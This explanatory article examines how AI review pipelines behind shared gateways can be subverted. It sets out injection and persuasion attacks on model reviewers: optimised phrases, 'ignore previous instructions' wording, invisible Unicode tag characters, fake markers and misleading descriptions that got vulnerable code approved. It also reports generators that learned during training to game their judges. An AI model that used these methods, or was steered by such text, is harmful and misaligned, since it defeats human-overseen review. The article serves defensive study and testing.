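# Prompt injection and data leaks in AI review pipelines that share a gateway

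## How an AI review pipeline works behind a shared gateway

An AI review pipeline is a chain of software steps in which a language model judges a piece of text or code before an organisation uses it. The generator is the model or person that produces the piece, and the reviewer is the model that judges it. The verdict is the reviewer's decision in the form the next program acts on: approve, reject, or a score.

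AI review is best documented for code. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives the total for its own AI reviewer in the title of *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Cloudflare, a network and security company, gave fuller figures in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). In 30 days its internal system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval to join the shared code. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Cloudflare does not regard the system as a replacement for human review, but the system can approve or block a change without a person.

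The generator and the reviewer both call models from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many organisations send all of these calls through an AI gateway, a server that sits between applications and providers and authenticates, checks, routes and logs each call. The teams, applications and customers that share the gateway are its tenants.

### Why the calls go through one server

The most obvious reason to use a gateway is to manage keys. A provider key is the secret an organisation uses to make and pay for calls to a provider. Without a gateway, every laptop and build server that uses a model would need a copy. With one, the provider key stays in one place, and the gateway issues each tenant a virtual key that works only at that gateway. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, an administrator can tie each virtual key to a list of models, a budget and a rate limit. Anthropic's documentation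 for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes the same arrangement, in which each developer has a personal gateway credential and a single provider credential is used for all forwarded traffic.

Organizations also use a shared gateway because all their model requests pass through it. Each request carries a tenant's key, so the gateway can charge the cost to a team. One configuration change can move everyone to another provider. The gateway also provides a single place to enforce rules about who may use which model and whether a provider may keep the data, and to collect logs.

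Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) describes the company's own gateway, which carries about 20 million requests a month from coding assistants and the code reviewer. The company has 295 teams using AI tools. For the coding assistants, a small program in front of the gateway removes the employee's login token, adds the real key, and replaces the employee's email address with a random identifier. Cloudflare's engineers credit several later features to having a "single choke point", which would also be valuable to an attacker because requests from both kinds of tool pass through it.

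A gateway controls and logs only the calls that reach it, and review calls can easily bypass it. Anthropic's gateway requires a person to sign in through a browser, so Anthropic tells customers in its documentation to connect unattended build pipelines directly to the provider. Automated reviewers often run in these pipelines, so a company could have a complete gateway log of its developers' calls but no record there of the review calls used to approve their code.

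### A billing change and two reviewers

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, the generator, to change how its billing program calculates refunds. The generator reads the ticket, edits some files and opens a merge request. One reviewer checks whether the code is correct and sees only what the pipeline sends it. A second reviewer looks for security flaws and can use tools to open other files in the repository. The pipeline merges the change if both approve.

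A human-resources team at the same company uses a model to score job applications and summarise sick-leave cases. The team has no connection to billing, but its calls pass through the same gateway under a different virtual key.

### The path of one call

The pipeline starts the call by building a prompt. Cloudflare's system combines the merge request's metadata, its comments, the findings of earlier reviews, the paths to the changed code and any custom instructions. It leaves the code on disk, where up to seven specialised reviewers open the parts they need. A coordinating model then evaluates their findings.

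Much of this material comes from the people whose work is being reviewed. The content under review is everything the reviewer reads that the content's author could influence, including titles, comments and file names as well as the changed lines. GitHub's reviewer also reads linked issues and other pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests), which may have different authors. Sometimes the author's words change the result by design. For example, when a Cloudflare developer answers a finding with "won't fix", the coordinator treats the finding as resolved on the next run.

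The pipeline then sends the prompt to the gateway with the billing team's virtual key. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks for the key in a cache, then in its database if it isn't there, and checks the key's budget. It then checks rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. These checks establish which tenant sent the call but not who wrote the text in it, so a sentence that a stranger planted in the ticket also goes to the gateway under the billing team's credentials.

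Next, the gateway applies guardrails, automatic checks that can block, alter or flag a request or a response. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lists four points at which they can run: before the model call, alongside it, after it, or later on the logged copy. A guardrail that runs alongside the call can withhold the answer, but the provider already has the prompt. One that scans only the logged copy can't block anything. LiteLLM also lets an administrator exempt the results of tool calls from scanning. In the billing example, the correctness reviewer's input would still be scanned, but most of the security reviewer's would not, because the security reviewer fetches most of its material through tools.

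Once the request passes, the gateway picks a provider account, attaches the provider key, translates the request into the provider's format if necessary, and forwards it. If the call fails, LiteLLM retries it on another deployment of the same model and can then fall back to a different group of models. Cloudflare's pipeline similarly switches from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 when the newer model is overloaded. The model that reviews the change may therefore differ from the one the pipeline requested.

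The response returns through any output guardrails to the pipeline, and the gateway logs the call, though the order of these steps varies. LiteLLM returns the response first and logs in the background, so no database write slows the request. The pipeline can therefore merge the refund change before any audit record exists. An audit record is the stored evidence of one AI call, its checks, its result and what the pipeline did with it. A system is fail-open if it lets a call or verdict proceed when a required check or log write does not complete, and fail-closed if it stops the call or verdict. Background logging is fail-open unless something downstream waits for the record.

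In the last step, Cloudflare's coordinator uses a fixed table to decide what happens to the merge request. Any critical finding blocks the merge, several warnings that form a pattern revoke an earlier approval, and a single warning in otherwise clean code still gets an approval with comments. A person can override the whole process with a set phrase, which happened 288 times in the 30 days, or on 0.6 percent of merge requests. Cloudflare kills a reviewer that has been silent for a minute and aborts whatever is still running after 25 minutes. If a review doesn't finish or its output is unreadable, the outcome is "no verdict", which never counts as approval. A pipeline that only counted findings would treat a crashed review as clean, because it reports no problems.

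### What the gateway can read

Encryption protects the call on its way to the gateway and again on its way to the provider, but not inside the gateway. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway ends the client's encrypted session and opens its own to the provider. Prompts, responses, tool inputs and outputs, and any credentials in the traffic are therefore readable inside the gateway for the duration of each request. This is by design, because guardrails need readable text to scan.

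Sharing a gateway puts the billing code and the sick-leave cases in the same server's memory, and often in the same logs. The pipeline also has no independent way to check what comes back because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Substituting a long answer would take some work, but a verdict is easier to replace because it can be one word.

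### Why a model can take data for instructions

Prompt injection occurs when a model is given text as data but follows it as an instruction. A reviewer model that follows instructions in the content it is reviewing has been hijacked. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases handle commands and values differently, and a "parameterised" query guarantees that user input is treated as a value. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It receives both as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token. David C's example is a review pipeline in which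 a recruiter's model scores CVs, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

Developers put role tags around each part of a chat model's input to label it as coming from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output less authority than a user's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from that activity which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put real user messages inside tool tags. In all four models tested, the classifiers still gave the user label an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and gave the correct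 label, tool, no more than 20 percent.

Attacks succeeded more often when this misreading was stronger. The same researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages, introduced it in 212 different ways, and made 1,000 attempts on an agent whose only job was to summarise the page. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, was 2 percent where the command registered least as user text and 70 percent where it registered most. Differences in the wording around the command could explain some of that spread, but the relation held even among the attempts that openly claimed to come from the user. The largest of the four models has 120 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to much larger ones.

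Tags can make a model more likely to follow an instruction. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, studied attacks in which a tool result contains a forged copy of the markers that separate one turn of a conversation from the next. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, can pass such a forgery to the model as the genuine reserved token or as a string of ordinary fragments. On three of four families of open-weight models, using ordinary fragments cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording. The two studies are reasonably consistent, since a genuine marker adds weight to an instruction, but an instruction can work without one if its wording is convincing.

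A company that buys its models from a provider cannot choose the encoding, because the tokenizer runs on the provider's server. The company also cannot tell from the gateway's log which encoding was used, because the log shows the same characters either way.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the harm depends mostly on what the deputy can do. In the billing example, the correctness and security reviewers can both give a wrong verdict, but the security reviewer can also open files.

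### Who might attack, and what they could reach

The attacker who needs the least access is someone who writes content the reviewer reads, since this person has no virtual key and never contacts the gateway. In the billing example, it could be a customer whose complaint ends up in the ticket, or the maintainer of an outside library from which the agent copies a comment. The agent need not be malicious. In June 2026, Microsoft reported attempts of this sort in public code repositories, including instructions placed in a type of comment that a browser hides but a model reads. The obvious targets are the verdict and, if the reviewer has tools, the data it can open.

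Another tenant, such as someone in human resources, can already send valid calls to the gateway, and so can a thief with that team's virtual key. They should not be able to see the billing team's prompts or logs, but whether they can depends on how well the gateway isolates its tenants. Even without that access, they may be able to disrupt reviews. If a rate limit covers the whole server, one tenant can use it up, and the reviewers then return no verdict.

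An intruder in the gateway could be an outsider who has broken in or an administrator who misuses their access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists insiders who alter configuration files or read sensitive information. If the company rents its gateway from a third party, the intruder could also be the operator. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey that found 9 of 428 such services inserted malicious tool calls into responses and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. An intruder in the gateway can read both teams' data and rewrite a verdict without fooling any model.

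The intruder can also reach the logs, which the company needs to discover what else the intruder has done. *LLM in the Middle* counts missing logs as a separate threat because they let an attacker act undetected. If an intruder turns a rejection of the refund change into an approval and edits the log to match, the change is merged and the company has no reason to look again because its records are consistent.

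## How text under review can change the reviewer's verdict

Unlike an intruder in the gateway, someone who can write only the content under review has to get the reviewer itself to give the wrong verdict. They can try this with an instruction, a false claim or an optimised phrase.

An instruction tells the reviewer what to decide. In the billing example, a comment in the refund code might contain an order to approve the change, either in plain view or hidden from human readers. A false claim gives the reviewer bad information but leaves its task unchanged. For example, the description might include a false statement that the deleted check was redundant or that the security team has already approved the change. An optimised phrase is a string of words, found by an attacker through automated search, that raises a model's scores. It need not give an order or make a claim about the content.

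A false claim contains no command for a filter to find. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that injection filters recognise commands by their typical wording, while catching attacks that work through content requires comparing the verdicts of several models. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the broader problem "judgment manipulation" and proposes that an agent's decision should stay the same when someone adds text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Self-praise in a scientific paper is one example of such text. The standard is harder to apply to code. If the description of the refund change says that another component already checks the amount, the reviewer has to verify the claim, because it would affect the correct verdict if true.

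### Instructions that a generator passes on

A coding agent can carry a planted instruction into a merge request even if nobody working on the change is hostile. For example, the agent may read the instruction in an outside library's README, the file that explains how to install and use the library. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tests agents on real README files with planted instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) explains that such text persists because each new step is added to the agent's existing context, so the agent reads the instruction again at every later decision. Each time, it may act on the instruction or copy it into a comment or description. If it copies the instruction, the reviewer receives it as the work of the company's own agent.

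Planted text may affect the reviewer even if the generator doesn't copy it. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) studied chains in which each agent forms a judgement partly from what the previous agent told it. Planted comments shifted the judgement of the agent that read them, and a mirrored set of comments shifted it the other way. Hiding the comments from the later agents cut the shift by 54 percent over two handoffs but did not remove it. The agents almost never restated the planted claims, so someone reading their messages would have had trouble finding the cause. These agents passed on opinions rather than code, so the figure may not apply to merge requests. The billing team could still face the same difficulty, because the planted text could be missing from the log of the review call and appear only in the generator's earlier calls.

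The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what happens after it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) uses a pipeline with supervisor, researcher, validator and executor agents. It counts bypassed reviews separately from unauthorised actions, because a permission check can still stop an action that the validator wrongly let through. The billing pipeline has no such check between approval and merging.

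A generator can also learn to manipulate its reviewer without any planted text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied a model trained with another language model judging its answers. The trained model's answers contained many injection attempts, including false signals that the text had ended, and repeated claims of their own quality. Apparently nobody had asked for this, and the training rewarded whatever the judge scored highly. A company that tunes its generator on its reviewer's verdicts could have the same problem.

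### Attacks on model judges since 2024

Most of the early research concerned "judges", models that score answers or choose the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies of them, nine of which deal with attacks. In one of the first, from 2024, Raina and colleagues used a small open model to search for words that raised its scores. These phrases, some only four words long, led larger models such as GPT-3.5 to give top marks to whatever text came before them. The phrases worked less well when a model compared two texts than when it scored one. A reviewer that approves or rejects a single merge request is closer to the scoring case.

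In the same year, Shi and colleagues published JudgeDeceiver, which generates injected text by mathematically optimising it to produce the attacker's chosen verdict, to work wherever the attacker's answer appears in the list of candidates, and to read naturally enough to get past a filter. Its average success rates on four open models were 89 to 99 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the best handwritten injection. Text optimised on Llama 3 8B also succeeded in 88 percent of attempts on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 percent on GPT-4, so the attacker did not need access to the target model.

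Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, submitted in place of an answer, could get a judge to mark it correct in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer. One model began submitting such responses during training, without being taught to, and eventually submitted almost nothing else. In tests of 15 attacks on 12 models using RobustJudge, a framework from the same year, the wording of the judge's own prompt could change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

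An attacker may also be able to change the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it how to evaluate. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) compared attackers who controlled this prompt with attackers who controlled only the content. They tested four attacks: a plain command, a command after a run of rare words, a command wrapped in relevant-looking text, and a version improved by automated search. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed which of two answers won. Averaged over five models and four tasks, success rates ranged, depending on the attack, from 35.7 to 53.2 percent for attackers who controlled only the content and from 47.2 to 68.5 percent for those who controlled the system prompt. The gap was 11.5 to 16.4 points, which Al Masoud and colleagues summarise as 15 points on average.

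The models in that comparison, among them GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemma 3, are now old, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. Two patterns may still hold. Code review was the hardest of the four tasks to attack, with success rates of 32.7 to 51.8 percent, compared with 50.3 to 68.7 percent for the two tasks about human preferences. Changing a score was also easier than changing a decision. The strongest attack succeeded in 45.7 percent of attempts on GPT-4, but Maloyan and Namiot report that 26.3 percent of attacks changed its verdict.

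In a shared gateway, the people who could reach the system prompt include an intruder and any administrator who can edit review instructions. They would not need to insert a command to change the reviewer's verdict. In a 2026 study also included in the survey, Ding and colleagues made small edits to a judge's written criteria. The edits cut the judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9 percent, but it still did well on the benchmark used to validate it, so a team that reran its usual tests after such an edit would probably see nothing wrong. Independent evaluators also rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals.

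### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

David C's example of a CV with a hidden sentence has a counterpart in scientific publishing. In 2025, *Nature* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts for any language model that might review them. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now classes hiding such instructions as research misconduct.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured how well hidden instructions sway AI reviewers. They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed each paper twice, once as submitted and once with an added instruction at the start to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review. The researchers altered the font so that a person saw something like a copyright notice while software extracted the instruction.

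The table gives, for six of the models, the share of papers whose score rose. Each share covers only papers that the same model had first scored below 8 out of 10.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
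| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

For the susceptible models, the change in score was often large enough to affect the verdict. Gemini 3 Flash raised between 62.6 and 69.4 percent of the papers it had scored low to 8 or above, which the researchers treat as an acceptance-level score. GPT-5.4 did this for at most 4.9 percent.

The instruction may not have caused all of the small rises at the bottom of the table. Li and colleagues report how often scores went up but not how often they went down, and a model may score a paper slightly differently after any change to its text. The same doubt applies to their finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer weaknesses in about 39 percent of its low-scoring papers, even though it seldom raised the score. If the effect is real, an instruction can make the report milder for the human reader without changing the reviewer's verdict.

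### Why the results differ between models and venues

Some of the difference comes from the models, and a model's provider predicted its resistance better than its release date did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to influence as Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, resisted much better than either.

The percentages count only papers that a model scored below 8, so a lenient model's percentages rest on very few cases. Llama 3.3 70B raised the score of every such paper from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, but there were only about 20 in the first group and 10 in the second. GPT-5.4-mini scored nearly every paper below 8, so its percentages cover almost the whole sample, including many papers far from acceptance.

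The rating scales also differ. For NeurIPS the models could give any whole number from 1 to 10, while for ICLR they could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The smallest possible rise from a 6 on the ICLR scale is to 8, so a slightly more favourable opinion either leaves the score unchanged or moves it across the threshold. On the NeurIPS scale, it can add a point without crossing the threshold. GPT-5.4-mini raised the scores of 22.1 percent of the NeurIPS papers but took none of them to 8.

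None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 91.9 percent at ICLR 2023 to 25.8 percent at ICLR 2025. The scale and the instruction were the same, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such fall. The benchmark did not test possible causes. A model's resistance on one set of documents evidently does not reliably predict its resistance on another, even when both come from the same conference.

Li and colleagues tested the wording and position of injected instructions on Gemini 3 Flash alone, with fewer than 100 low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023. An instruction at the end of the paper raised 91.1 percent of scores, compared with 73.4 percent at the start and 58.2 percent in the middle. Repeating the instruction did not help. Wording had the largest effect. A request for a specific top score worked on every paper, but a request to leave out negative points worked on only 36.7 percent. Adding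 the familiar order to ignore previous instructions seemed counterproductive. A request for a positive review raised 84.8 percent of scores on its own, but only 73.4 percent with that order in front.

The main benchmark used that weaker wording at the start of the paper, so its figures for Gemini 3 Flash are well below what an attacker could achieve. The importance of wording also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that an injected command works more often when the surrounding text makes it register as a user's request.

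Operators therefore need to test the exact model and prompt their pipeline uses, on the kind of content it reviews. Gateway fallback complicates this because a hidden instruction that failed against a resistant model may work if the gateway switches to a susceptible one during an outage.

### False claims in code review

Code reviewers face claims more than commands, because every merge request comes with an explanation of why the change is a good idea. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested how much the explanation matters. They reversed 150 historical security fixes to bring the vulnerabilities back, and presented each change under 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight reviewers could inspect the changes and search the repository. Their instructions did not mention security.

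The most effective descriptions cited something the reviewer could not check, such as an earlier approval or a compatibility requirement in outside software. The weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35 percent of the changes with these descriptions. GLM-5, a mid-ranking model in the test, was most vulnerable to claims of prior approval. For the changes it approved after such a claim, it rejected the same code more than 80 percent of the time under other descriptions. GLM-5 could therefore often detect the problem, but the claim led it to approve the change anyway.

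Descriptions that contradicted the code were less effective at misleading reviewers. When the text listed ten harmless edits but the change only deleted security checks, even a small model often noticed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust overall. Opus pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 percent and relied on examining the code more thoroughly.

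The rejection rates for the weaker models are probably too low. To make the test harder, Melo and colleagues kept a merge request only if Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had already approved it, and then included both models among the eight reviewers. The comparison between descriptions of the same code is more informative than the absolute rates.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested false claims on working review set-ups from 20 software projects, ten using Claude Code and ten using CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. The researchers reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. When the description was neutral, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16.

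Only one of 264 attempts to persuade the reviewer with fixed templates turned a rejection into an approval, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. The templates claimed, for instance, that an expert had written the code or that it was correct. Some claims backfired by drawing attention to a change that had passed with a neutral description.

Tailored arguments were far more successful. When another model wrote the description and revised it after each rejection, 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities eventually got through, including the four that had passed without any persuasion. An attacker can refine a description this way on a private copy of the reviewer, so the real reviewer sees only the final version. One description contained a mathematical "proof" that unauthorised access was impossible, and the reviewer gave the change full marks for security. In another case,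 CodeRabbit searched the code for a protective function and found its name in a comment, which the search could not distinguish from a use of the function.

In repeat reviews of the same merge requests, Claude Code approved again 76 percent of the time and CodeRabbit 66 percent. This inconsistency offers little protection if the pipeline merges after a single approval.

Removing the persuasive text stopped 28 of the 32 successful attacks. Deleting the description stopped 16, and deleting commit messages and code comments as well stopped 12 more. The remaining four were the changes that had passed with a neutral description. But a reviewer without the description doesn't know what the change is for. In the billing example, the security reviewer might manage without it, but the correctness reviewer needs to know what the refund rule should be.

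### The October 2026 study of 159 vulnerabilities

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and stricter test, using 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit, from 132 repositories. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and the exploit still worked on the approved code. The reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. Each attack had up to five reviews per vulnerability.

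Text alone rarely got a vulnerability past the reviewer. The most successful method, from Alexopoulos and colleagues, rewrites the description after each rejection. It worked for 13 of the 159 vulnerabilities (8.2 percent) with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer and 2 (1.3 percent) with GPT-5.5. Trying five of the misleading descriptions from Melo and colleagues, one after another, worked for 7 (4.4 percent) with Sonnet 5 and 2 (1.3 percent) with GPT-5.5. False security analyses in code comments got 2 vulnerabilities past each reviewer.

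These figures are much lower than the 32 out of 33 in the earlier study. The limit of five reviews does not explain the drop for Claude Code, because all 17 of its earlier successes came within five reviews. The October reviewers used newer models and could run the code, which the earlier researchers had not allowed Claude Code to do. Their prompt also required them to inspect every changed part independently, and the vulnerabilities were different. Any of these differences could account for the drop, and neither study isolates their effects. The lower figures may not apply to a team that runs an older model with a brief prompt.

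A hostile contributor who revised the code itself succeeded on 20.8 percent of the vulnerabilities when the Sonnet 5 reviewer explained its objections in full, and on 11.9 percent when it gave only a verdict. But honest contributors need those explanations too. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which coding agents repaired 21 percent of rejected patches when given an explanation and 8 percent without one. They suggest giving full feedback on ordinary problems and withholding the details once a security issue appears.

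Text helped the attacker much more when combined with changes to the code. A contributor who could revise the code, the description and the replies to the reviewer succeeded on 70 of the 159 vulnerabilities (44.0 percent). The low rates for text alone therefore understate the risk from a contributor who controls the whole merge request, as most contributors do.

### What the tested defences caught

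Gong and colleagues then tried five stronger reviewers on the 33 code-revision attacks that had got past the default Sonnet 5 reviewer. One used a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same prompt. The other four kept Sonnet 5 and added a task. In the static scan, the reviewer ran a program that looks for known patterns of faulty code and could not approve the change while a confirmed finding remained. In the full recheck, it reread the whole change in every round. In the root-cause check, it had to judge whether the revision prevented the underlying security violation. In the exploit test, it was given a working exploit to run. A real team would not have one for an unknown flaw, so this test is an idealised reference.

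All the reviewers also examined the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, which tested whether extra suspicion would make them reject good code.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught (of 33) | Cost of reviewing the attacks | Genuine fixes rejected (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, Sonnet 5 | 0 | $12 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1, same prompt | 18 | $96 | 0 |
| Static scan | 20 | $50 | 0 |
| Full recheck | 22 | $53 | 0 |
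| Root-cause check | 23 | $52 | 0 |
| Exploit test | 29 | $73 | 0 |

The root-cause check, which changes what the reviewer has to check, looks like the best value of the practical options. It caught five more attacks than switching to the stronger model did, for a little over half the price.

The catch rates may be somewhat inflated. The default reviewer's rate is zero because the sample consists of attacks it had approved, and Gong and colleagues did not run it again on the same cases. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, about a quarter of Claude Code's approvals changed to a different verdict on a repeat review with no new defence, so some of the 18 to 23 catches could be luck. The test also left out the 126 vulnerabilities that the default reviewer had not approved, so it can't show whether a stronger reviewer would have approved any of them.

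It is encouraging that none of the 33 fixes was falsely rejected, but the sample is so small that the true rate could still be about 10 percent. All 33 were also security fixes, and a suspicious reviewer might react differently to ordinary changes, such as a new refund rule.

The root-cause check sometimes failed because the reviewer looked for the wrong flaw. In one case it confirmed that an attacker could not tamper with JavaScript's shared object templates, but the actual flaw was a function that could call itself until the program crashed. Even the exploit test missed four attacks, for reasons that included an exploit that did not cover every route to the flaw, a substitute test for a different flaw, and missing software needed to run the test. Each of the 33 attacks was caught by at least one of the five defences, which is an argument for using several reviewers with different tasks.

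## How malformed content breaks a review

A reviewer can approve a bad change even when nobody has tried to influence the review. Suppose the refund change includes thousands of lines of new test data, and the pipeline cuts every diff (the listing of changed lines) at a fixed length. The test data comes first alphabetically, so the cut removes the refund code. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the part it receives, and the pipeline merges the refund code unreviewed.

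The table lists five faults of this sort. An attacker can cause any of them on purpose, but they also happen by accident.

| Fault | What the reviewer sees or returns | What a careless pipeline concludes | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content over a length limit | Only the first part of the change | The whole change is clean | Compare the text sent with the full change |
| Invisible characters or HTML comments | Text that people do not see on screen | People and the reviewer read the same text | Scan the raw text before the call |
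| Imitated markers | Content that seems to end early, then apparent pipeline text | The reviewer followed the pipeline's own prompt | Use a random marker for each call and search the content for it |
| Near-empty content | A blank or a stock phrase | The content passed | Require a minimum of real content |
| Empty, truncated or misformatted output | No usable decision | No findings, so approve | Read the verdict strictly |

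### Content cut off at a length limit

GitHub's Agentic Workflows run AI agents in automated repository jobs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system truncates titles, descriptions and comments at 0.5 megabytes or 65,000 lines, a limit few honest authors will reach. Code is more likely to be too long. A separate AI check inspects an agent's changes before they take effect. For large changes that make this check time out, GitHub's *Threat Detection* suggests several remedies, including truncating the content and splitting the change into smaller pull requests. Splitting still lets the check cover the whole change, but if the team truncates the content, the check can report no threats without having inspected the part that was cut.

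An earlier version of this check had a similar weakness. GitHub's *gh aw threat detection* describes a quick first pass that read each file up to a byte limit and ended the check if the result was clean. Threats, uncertainty, technical errors and malformed answers triggered a full analysis, but the listed triggers did not include files longer than the limit.

The reviewer may not notice a cut, especially if it falls between two files. The pipeline has both the full change and the text it sent, so an ordinary program can compare them. If something is missing, the pipeline can review the change in pieces or return no verdict. A reviewer that opens files itself, like the security reviewer in the billing example, avoids the cut but may skip a file or stop partway through one. The pipeline then needs a list of what the reviewer opened.

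### Text that people do not see

Many of the HTML comments that browsers hide are not malicious, unlike the ones where Microsoft found planted instructions. Project templates often use them to tell contributors which sections to fill in, and an AI reviewer could mistake a note about skipping the security checklist for an instruction to itself.

Some characters are invisible even in the raw text. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a block of 128 "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Terminals, chat programs and code editors have no symbols for these characters and display nothing, but a model's tokenizer processes them like other text. Of eight ways to plant instructions in tool descriptions, only the one using tag characters escaped human review.

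Models rarely act on invisible text unless they have help decoding it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint about the encoding, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. With a tool for running Python but no hint, the rate was 0 to 11 percent. With both the tool and a hint, it reached 98 to 100 percent in the worst combinations, because the models could write a program to decode the text. The hints were in the system prompt, which a content author cannot normally edit, so the highest rates are better evidence of what models can decode than of what an outsider could achieve.

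The encoding that worked also depended on the provider. With tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in invisible tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70 percent of the instructions written in zero-width characters, which are also invisible.

Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters. Removing all zero-width characters would damage emoji and some Indian scripts that need them. A short blocklist would miss other invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 had no visible effect. Some characters may be invisible in one program and visible in another.

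Removing hidden characters causes a further problem in code, because the reviewer judges the cleaned copy while the pipeline merges the original. It is safer to replace each hidden character with a visible label in the reviewer's copy, or to stop the review until a person has looked at the code.

### Imitated markers

A pipeline usually builds its prompt from labelled parts, with one label before the description and another before the code. If the content contains one of these labels, the reviewer may treat the text after it as a different part of the prompt. This can happen without malicious intent when a developer edits the reviewer's own prompt template, because the diff contains both the labels and review instructions.

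*Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) describes an attack, disclosed by the researcher Aonan Guan, on Gemini CLI Action, which runs Google's Gemini model in GitHub workflows. A pull request contained a fake "Trusted Content Section", and the agent posted its own API key in a comment.

A pipeline cannot control the provider's turn markers, which Zhan and colleagues studied, but it can control its own labels. It can generate a random label for each call and check that the content does not contain it. GitHub converts angle-bracket tags in user text to parentheses. This disables an imitated tag, but it would not change a heading written in ordinary words, and it would corrupt code that contains real tags.

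A random label prevents only an exact imitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted a fake system notice as the answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, marked the notice correct on 30 percent of the problems. The newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B did so on 0.6 percent.

### Near-empty content

If an applicant sends the human-resources team a scanned CV and the software extracts no text from it, the model is left to score a blank page. Research on maths and general-knowledge questions suggests that the model may not give it a low score.

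*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten near-empty answers, including a single space, on judges that were also given the correct answer. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6 percent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent. The rates varied widely between subjects. Claude accepted the single space on 57.7 percent of one set of maths problems but never on a set of mixed general questions.

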